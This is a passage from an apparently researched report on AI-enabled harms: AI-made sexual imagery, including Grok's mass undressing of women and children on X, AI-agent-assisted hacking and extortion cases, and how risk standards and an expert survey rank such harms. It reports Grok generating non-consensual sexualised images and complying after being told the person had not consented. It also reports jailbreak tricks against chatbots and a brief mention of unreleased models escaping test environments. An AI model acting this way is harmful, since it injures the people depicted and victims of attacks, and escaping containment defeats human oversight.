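Wired and Indicator counted publicly reported cases of AI-made sexual imagery at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students, according to Daffalla and colleagues. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. A far larger set of cases in South Korea in 2024 was organised through Telegram groups and involved more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Press counts include only cases that someone complained about and a journalist heard of, so they are minimums.

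### Child abuse imagery

*Harm without limits* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation, includes both the Spanish and Korean cases. The foundation is a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to search for sexual images of children and get them taken down. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

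The 26,385% rise means little because it started from so small a base, but the change behind it was real. Internet Watch Foundation analysts first documented fully synthetic abuse videos in 2024, when the films flickered and jerked. A year later, they found that realistic ones were common. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe of UK law's three categories of abuse imagery, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

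AI-made material is still a small part of everything the foundation deals with. The count understates how much there is, because analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or attached data indicates it. As fakes improve, more of them will be recorded as photographs. The figure of 8,029 items also overstates the number of children depicted, since some items show no identifiable child and some children appear repeatedly.

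Some of the people in AI-made images were photographed being abused years ago. The foundation follows one woman, whom it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders use the old pictures of her to make new ones. Analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and that the scene never took place. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors of photographed abuse constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates generative AI, which offenders can use to keep making new images long after the abuse has ended.

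AI-made sexual images of children also harm children they don't depict. Investigators who find an unfamiliar image must work out whether it shows a child in danger now. Every convincing fake takes time from finding real victims, and if police mistake a real victim for a synthetic one, that child may get no help.

### Grok

Offenders on the hidden forums that the foundation monitors tend to avoid commercial chatbots, because the company running the chatbot might keep records and identify the user. Users of X did not share this worry when they used its chatbot, Grok, which has a public account on the site. Anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok then posted the result where everyone could see it, including the person in the picture.

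Requests for Grok to undress women and children in images increased in late December 2025. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI made Grok and owned X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use then rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok had posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Users asked it to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users. One woman replied "Immediately delete this" to an image of herself.

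Three groups tried to measure how much of this was sexual. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to pick out images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X, extrapolated from a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied the start of the surge, and Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports its results.

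| Count by | Dates of material | Material examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, scaled up to 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, scaled up to 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | People in "minimal attire" | 53%, no total |

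All three figures are counts of pictures, not people. Users often made repeated requests about the same photograph, each more degrading than the last, so the number of people must be much smaller than the number of images. None of the three groups says how many people were depicted. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for this material, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person.

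"Sexualised" is also broader than "nude", since the Center for Countering Digital Hate included underwear and swimwear. According to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether the person had agreed. An image that someone made of himself in a bikini for fun, as Musk did, would therefore count. All these figures also leave out what people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, so they miss part of the total.

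The estimate for children needs the most care. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, chance alone puts the range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before any mistakes about age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate is neither a minimum nor a legal finding. Many of the images may fall short of the legal definition, though the estimate is still serious. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one in which a user had turned a selfie a child took before school into a picture of her in a bikini.

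On 8 January, X restricted image-making through Grok's account to paying users, which cut the volume sharply. About a week later, it said nobody could use the account to make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly did not fulfil requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the limits did not cover the separate Grok app and website. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still up.

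The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 428,000 posts between November and the end of March asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most date from the weeks around New Year, but people still posted more than 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok had apparently stopped complying on X.

Governments at first moved quickly against Grok, starting with Indonesia and Malaysia. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) reports that some national bans ended after new safety measures. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risk before changing its service and whether it removed illegal images fast enough (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine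 X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*) and opened its own case.

Producing the 1.8 million images took nine days, but after eleven months it was still not settled whether X had broken the rules. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom was still deliberating in mid-October. It also mentions further restrictions on Grok, and Reuters tests in which the chatbot kept complying after users told it that the person had not consented. The Commission's case remained open in early December, when the EU's ban on nudify tools took effect. Vergnolle points out that the risk reports that EU law requires from X had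 never mentioned Grok.

### What a count of money leaves out

AI-made sexual imagery of real people barely shows up in the FBI's figures for losses to internet crime. Extortion of every kind made up only about a third of one per cent of the AI-related losses in 2025. A nude image made to humiliate someone, with no demand for payment, adds nothing to the total. The Grok episode would add very little compared with the Arup video call. The clearest payments in the Grok episode were for the subscriptions X began to require, which were not losses to the victims.

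Victims describe other kinds of loss. In the Henry survey, 87% said the images had affected their health, well-being, relationships, career or finances. About half had deleted a social media account or changed their privacy settings, which for a teenager may mean losing touch with friends, and for a journalist or politician means losing part of their audience. Complaint forms are also unlikely to record the income lost when a career is cut short.

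The threat of AI-made sexual imagery also harms people who have never been depicted in it. The Internet Watch Foundation cites British research from 2026 in which 60% of young people worried that someone would use AI to make inappropriate images of them. Some women respond to that risk by posting less or staying out of public life, a harm that no count of victims would include.

One could put a money value on fear and lost privacy, as courts do when they award damages. Calculating a total would still require the number of victims, and for teenagers that estimate differs about ninefold between the American and Australian surveys.

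## Have generative models made hacking and extortion worse?

Generative models have very probably made skilled attackers faster. AI companies have caught groups that left most of a break-in to AI agents, programs that let a model carry out a long series of actions on its own. Researchers who study criminal forums have found much less change among ordinary offenders. Nobody has measured how many attacks would not have happened without AI.

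### From a weak point to a ransom demand

An attacker first needs a way in, such as a stolen password, an employee who clicks on a phishing email, or a vulnerability, which is a mistake in software that lets outsiders do things they shouldn't be able to do. Models have become good at spotting vulnerabilities, partly because they train on so much public code. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. They caution that success at reading source code doesn't reliably carry over to attacks on systems whose code the attacker cannot see.

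Next, the attacker writes malicious software (malware) and disguises it from security products. Attackers seem to use models most at this stage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop attack tools, nearly always malware, and 65% had used it to disguise files or code.

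The attacker then has to get from the first computer to more valuable ones. Networks differ and somebody may be watching, so the attacker has to make decisions along the way. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used Claude for this step, although 56% used it to collect data from compromised computers. Finally, an extortionist has to decide how much to ask for and write the demand, and criminals have used models for both.

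These percentages describe attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so they may not hold for attackers in general. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score measures how worrying the misuse looked, and an account could earn points even if its user never broke into anything. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

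### What Anthropic and OpenAI caught

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* lists healthcare, government, emergency services and religious institutions among the targets. The attackers threatened to publish stolen data rather than encrypting it, and demanded up to half a million dollars, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Foils AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) adds that they used Claude to work out ransoms from victims' financial data and write the ransom notes. All three accounts rely on Anthropic's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering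 misuse of AI* (August 2025) also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware.

The next major case, in November 2025, was a spying campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. The attackers connected Claude Code to open-source tools that security testers use. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Guru and colleagues report that the group got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Anthropic's estimate and the rebuttal could both be right, since an agent can do nearly all the work on a break-in that fails.

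Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes larger operations. Several involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

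Smaller groups and lone attackers have also used AI. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using stolen access to AI models and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until it went undetected. Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on how the group stole data and delivered malware, which gives the Russian case some outside support, but Anthropic does not claim that Microsoft also confirmed AI's role.

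Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. People still picked the targets and decided how to make money from the results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so a more automated attack isn't necessarily more harmful.

OpenAI gave a more modest assessment in late 2025, writing in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and had not gained new offensive capability from its models. Outside evidence supports some of its cases. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware, and their traces overlap with a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. The accounts in OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) overlap with hacking groups that two other security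 companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, were already tracking. These overlaps help identify the hackers but don't show how much ChatGPT helped them.

### How far automation had got by November 2026

Google sees more of what happens to victims, because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. It also sells security products, and its announcements can sound more dramatic than the evidence warrants. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group declared a "new operational phase" in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), in which malware alters its own behaviour while running. Three months later Bengio and colleagues still called such malware experimental. The malware depends on an outside AI service, and the provider can disable it by suspending the attacker's account.

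Google's evidence became stronger in May 2026, when it reported the first "zero-day" attack code that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one let attackers get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group planned to use it on a mass scale, but its own mistakes probably hindered the plan. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* offers another explanation, that Google may have stopped the attack by discovering the flaw. The maker has since issued a patch, confirming that the flaw was real, but the claim that AI helped to develop the attack rests on Google's analysis.

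In September Google described a case that Mandiant had investigated. An attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used a set of AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations in under six hours. However, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google as saying it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks in the wild.

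Two months later, Google had found a server running a system called exploit_agent. The system analysed software updates, identified the flaws they fixed, then wrote and ran code to attack those flaws, without human involvement in those stages. The server's contents suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google still distinguished this from an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end. In February, Bengio and colleagues had found no reports of such an attack, and there were apparently still none in mid-November, although agents could by then handle several stages in a row.

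The best outside support for this trend comes from the FBI, which does not sell AI products. On 13 November it warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, an open-source agent tool for testing security, since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) lists finance, energy and healthcare among the sectors they attacked. According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. One weakness of the tools, for now, is that they leave recognisable traces in network traffic.

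### What ordinary offenders do with AI

Hughes and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked at what offenders tell each other. They drew 97,895 threads from an archive of more than 100 million posts from open forums and chat channels about cybercrime. The threads were started between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained AI-related words. The team analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

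Forum members were very interested in AI but seldom reported success with it. Many asked for free access to "dark AI" services such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but hardly anyone described a useful result. The apparent developers of one service admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". People who could already program saved time on routine code. Beginners gained little, because they could not recognise the model's mistakes and because ready-made attack scripts were already easy to get. AI made more difference to businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

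Although their paper is critical, Hughes and colleagues also found unexpected evidence that safeguards work. From late 2024, users complained that tricks for bypassing the main chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and worked for only a few days or a week. A determined person could still succeed, but the extra effort made it harder to build a business on these tricks.

The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members widely adopted Claude, as ordinary programmers did, mainly for the general software that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Others announced finished AI-assisted projects, then complained that they couldn't make money from them.

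A second study, of the dark web forum Dread, supports the same conclusion. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related terms in about 373,000 posts and comments made in nine fraud communities between February 2018 and January 2026. Only 0.30% contained one. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, but from a base of 1.4 a month. Most of the mentions were in the hacking community. The bank fraud community had three in all, and the money laundering community had five. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge, which seems too strong, since even in the hacking community only about one post or comment in a hundred mentions it.

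Counting words in forum posts measures how often people discuss AI, not how often they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a script has little reason to mention it on a forum, and people who commit no crimes also discuss news stories about AI crime.

The forum studies and the company reports mostly describe different people. Hughes and colleagues could not see invitation-only groups or criminals who communicate privately, and they expect more professional operations to behave differently. Anthropic selected its most striking cases. A few capable groups could therefore have gained a great deal while the average forum member gained almost nothing. The FBI's warning about ARTEX is harder to reconcile with the forum research, since it suggests that beginners now benefit too. But the criminal use of ARTEX that the FBI describes began in August 2026, after both studies had stopped collecting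 data, so the finding that AI does little for beginners may already be out of date.

The evidence doesn't show whether AI has increased the total amount of hacking. Bengio and colleagues cite a 92.7% increase in the volume of data that ten major ransomware families stole, but judge that AI's contribution to data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Some of the recorded growth in attacks may also come from better detection. Victims of hacking, like victims of fraud, usually can't tell whether AI was involved.

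### Thousands of flaws at once

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of software flaws. Guru and colleagues describe an early version, Mythos Preview, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic delayed the model's release in April because it feared misuse, according to a Fortune item reproduced in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Anthropic also set up Project Glasswing to study the model's offensive abilities before the wider public could use it.

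A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them before criminals find them. Finding flaws used to take scarce experts, but the work that follows still takes people, who have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every user has to install the fix. If a model finds flaws faster than people can do all this, the result is a long list of known weaknesses that would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

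Each published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* explains that agents can compare a program before and after an update, identify the flaw that was fixed, and build an attack on it. Human experts could do this too, but more slowly, which gave users time to update. A phone that updates itself overnight will probably end up safer, but a hospital that can't easily switch off its equipment to update it may be worse off, at least for a while.

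There is little sign that criminals have used Mythos itself. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos-class models in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. Google thought it unlikely that Mythos had produced the zero-day attack reported in May, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

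But withholding the strongest model delays attackers only for a limited time. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Anthropic's weaker models to search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Attackers can also escape the developers' monitoring by switching to open-weight models.

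An agreed reliability test for AI security tools would help defenders more than attackers, and standards bodies could provide one. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to assure the quality of these tools. Operators of power stations or hospitals hesitate to use a tool that might fail unpredictably, while an attacker can try anything and discard what doesn't work.

### Why cyber belongs on both lists

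Institutions classify cyberattacks differently. The American centre at NIST groups them with biological and chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, lists criminal misuse and risks to critical systems among the dangers that already cause considerable harm. Its catastrophic category consists mainly of loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

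Cyber tests are unusually useful to a standards body for the effort they take, because extortionists and saboteurs use the same hacking skills. Testing what a model knows about pathogens does not help today's fraud victims.

It is less clear that ordinary cybercrime will grow into a catastrophe, though some of the 2026 cases suggest how it could. A single break-in at a software supplier exposed about 200 other organisations. Anthropic reports that criminals who got into an energy company claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. In principle, someone who could switch enough chargers at once might disturb a grid. Extortionists have reasons to hold back that states and terrorists may not share, because they want a victim who can pay and want to avoid being pursued by a military.

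Hughes and colleagues doubt that an AI system will take control of critical infrastructure by hacking, though they acknowledge that a few unreleased models have escaped their test environments. They consider AI-enabled harassment, including sexual images of real people, more urgent than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

The two purposes may also call for different tests. A test for catastrophic risk would measure whether a model can discover new flaws and chain them together against a well-defended target. Most current victims are hit by simpler attacks. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. A standards body could test the most advanced hacking very well and still learn little about how easily a model helps someone try stolen passwords against ten thousand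 small firms.

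## How do risk standards rank harms, and can these be put on one scale?

Most risk standards rank a harm by how likely it is and how bad it would be. In principle this puts fraud and an AI-assisted pandemic on the same scale, but how they compare depends on the probability someone gives the pandemic and the price they put on a life, and defensible choices can change the result more than a thousandfold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on one scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top and fraud fell outside the top five, but the experts don't seem to have agreed on how to score a harm made up of many small losses.

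### Three definitions of risk

ISO 31000, the international risk management standard for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts this definition for AI. The objectives are those of the organisation using the standard. A company that runs a face-swap app would therefore count fake nudes as a risk if they threatened something it wanted, such as its place in the app stores. It could also make the safety of strangers one of its objectives, but the definition doesn't require that.

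ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to handle safety when they write a standard, defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition fits a faulty toaster well but a drained savings account less naturally, and a fake nude would count mainly through its effect on the victim's health.

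NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, also defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. It covers effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet, so it can be applied to fraud, sexual imagery and pandemics. But none of the three definitions specifies how to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, so a committee can follow any of them without deciding how many frauds are as bad as one death.

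### Expected loss, matrices and tolerance

The simplest way to rank harms is by expected loss. A 1% yearly chance of losing $50 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. Fraud happens every day, so its expected loss is roughly the total that victims lose in a year. Saeri and colleagues read ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks in this way and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. Dividing effort this way is a rule of thumb at best, because a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less work than a smaller one with an easy fix.

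Organisations without good numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Suppose each side has five levels and a risk's score is its likelihood level multiplied by its severity level. A near-certain harm of minor severity scores 5 × 2 = 10, and an unlikely catastrophe scores 2 × 5 = 10. If the minor harm costs $100,000 and the catastrophe is a 5% chance of losing $100 billion, their expected losses are about $100,000 and $5 billion, a 50,000-fold difference that the scores don't show. This may not matter for factory hazards of roughly similar size, but it matters a great deal when the risks range from a stolen password to a pandemic.

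Neither method determines when an organisation should stop. That depends on its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals, which NIST leaves each organisation to choose. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt NIST's framework for developers of large models and urge them to set thresholds in advance. They quote NIST's guidance that developers should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk if serious damage is about to happen, or if "severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present".

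Under this passage, a harm that is already happening is as good a reason to stop as a possible catastrophe. But NIST sets no threshold for "severe". Taken literally, the passage could halt most popular chatbots, since fraudsters use them. The passage applies more clearly to a nudify app, because harming people is the app's main function.

Some of the framework's more routine instructions favour present-day harms, and others favour long-term risks. Organisations should estimate the likelihood of each impact from evidence such as past uses and public incident reports. This evidence is plentiful for fraud and scarce for loss of control. They should also start measuring with the most significant risks, and document any that they cannot measure. Barrett and colleagues go further and want developers to track important risks that nobody can measure yet. Their summary of what could make a harm significant,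 severe or catastrophic includes weapons, loss of control, correlated bias, and a model's ability to manipulate or deceive people. The list doesn't mention fraud, which would presumably come under manipulation.

Tests of AI models rarely give a probability usable in any of these calculations. Chin distinguishes a hazard (such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons) from the event (somebody releases a pathogen) and the consequence (mass injury and death). Developers' tests mostly examine the hazard, but estimating a probability also requires knowing how many people would try and how many would succeed. The consequences of fraud are much easier to observe because victims file complaints, but it is hard to tell how much the model contributed.

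### Fraud and a 100-billion-dollar disaster

To compare fraud with a catastrophe of unknown probability, one can calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the two expected losses to match. Americans reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025. Dividing this by $100 billion, a common financial threshold for a catastrophe, gives 0.89%. A disaster of that size would therefore have the same expected annual loss as the reported fraud if it had a 0.89% chance of happening each year, or about once in 112 years.

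The answer depends a good deal on the fraud estimate. The Consumer Federation of America estimates true losses at $6.3 billion, allowing for victims who never report. One could also get a lower figure by assuming that AI caused only a quarter of the reported losses and that criminals would have taken the rest anyway. The quarter is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real share.

| Yearly US loss to AI fraud | Break-even chance of a $100 billion disaster, per year | The same over five years | Break-even chance of a $10 trillion disaster, per year |
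|---|---|---|---|
| $0.89 billion (reported) | 0.89% | 4.4% | 0.0089% |
| $6.3 billion (adjusted for under-reporting) | 6.3% | 28% | 0.063% |
| $0.22 billion (a quarter of reported losses) | 0.22% | 1.1% | 0.0022% |

Someone who thinks a $100 billion AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year would expect an average loss of $1 billion a year. That is slightly above the reported figure for fraud and far below the Consumer Federation's figure.

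The last column covers disasters that kill people. American regulators value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule. At that value, a million deaths, the other common threshold for a catastrophe, come to at least $10 trillion. The break-even probability for the reported fraud then falls to about one in 11,000 a year.

The calculation leaves out sexual abuse, which barely shows up in records of money lost, and whether a harm can be undone. A bank can sometimes recover a transfer, and some victims can rebuild their savings, but nobody can undo a pandemic or reliably recall a fake nude that has spread online. The calculation also compares US losses with a disaster that could strike anywhere. The United States has about a quarter of the world's economy, so if other countries lose money to AI fraud at the same rate, the break-even figures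 for the world would be about four times higher.

The disaster's probability, like the fraud losses, should include only what AI adds. If terrorists would have a 0.5% chance of success without a model and a 0.7% chance with one, only the extra 0.2 percentage points belong in the comparison. Some people also object on moral grounds to ranking harms by expected loss, however good the numbers are.

### What the 272 experts answered

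Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team, from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

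Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Fraud was rated by 93 experts, and weapons and cyberattacks by 84. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards ("business as usual"), and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

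The scale covered ten kinds of harm. These are three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
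| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

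| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
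| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The order within the top five means little, because the averages are within 0.05 of each other and the intervals overlap. The experts gave no combined estimate, and their separate estimates don't show that a catastrophe is nearly certain. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one, but these risks probably depend on each other and in places describe the same event.

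The experts expected practical safeguards to help with every risk. Their mean severity ratings fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Their estimated chance of a catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7% for competitive dynamics. It stayed above 10% for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation, and above 5% for all 24 risks. The high estimates may have fallen most simply because they started higher. The experts had only a one-sentence description of the safeguards, so they may have imagined quite different policies.

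Fraud was not among the five most severe risks. With safeguards, its chance of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, as it was for most of the risks. Fraud also missed the top five when all the experts, whatever their specialism, chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list, chosen by 26.8% of the experts.

The experts also rated who should deal with each risk. They assigned high responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", a group that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert objected that blaming a governance body for fraud is like holding a judge responsible for crime.

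### Many small losses on one scale

The survey's categories make it hard to rank existing harms. "Fraud and scams" includes humiliating or sexual imagery of real people, blackmail and student plagiarism. Child sexual abuse material comes under "toxic content". The survey groups cheaper malware with bioweapons and autonomous weapons under "weapons and cyberattacks", so a high score there could reflect concern about ransomware, a pandemic or both.

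Fraud's score is also surprisingly low given the definitions. Americans reported losing $893 million in 2025, well inside the "severe" band for money, which starts at $100 million. Losses at that rate would pass the threshold in about six weeks, or within a year if AI had caused only an eighth of them. An expert who added up losses and followed the instruction to use the highest level would have put all 100 points on "severe" or "catastrophic", for a mean of at least 4, but no risk in the study averaged more than 3.49.

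The FBI published its count after the survey ended, so the experts did not have it. Many of them may also have been thinking about single events rather than totals. The loss from the Arup video call, about $25.6 million, would count only as "substantial". The survey asked how likely each level of harm was over five years, and apparently let the experts decide whether to add small losses together.

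The experts' comments suggest that they did not all count losses the same way. One wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which makes sense if the expert was adding up losses over time and had spread $100 billion over five years. Another put the chance of severe harm from fraud at 5% and described a single attack, in which a criminal manipulates someone with access to a hospital or power grid. Adding up losses would also raise the scores for other risks, including cybercrime, so it would not necessarily put fraud at the top. But fraud's rank does depend on whether losses are added up, which the survey did not make clear.

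A third expert, commenting on AI that performs worse for some groups than others, asked whether harm meant the total amount or the difference from a world without AI, a question that also applies to fraud.

The financial bands also have a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Five years of fraud at the Consumer Federation's figure of $6.3 billion a year would total $31.5 billion, which fits no level. Saeri and colleagues created the gap after a pilot test, when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already did more than $10 billion in damage each year. The new threshold is in line with other work on global catastrophes. Reserving "catastrophic" for extreme events is reasonable, but some present-day harms would have counted as catastrophic under the original threshold.

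Another problem comes from averaging the levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an imaginary risk that has a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

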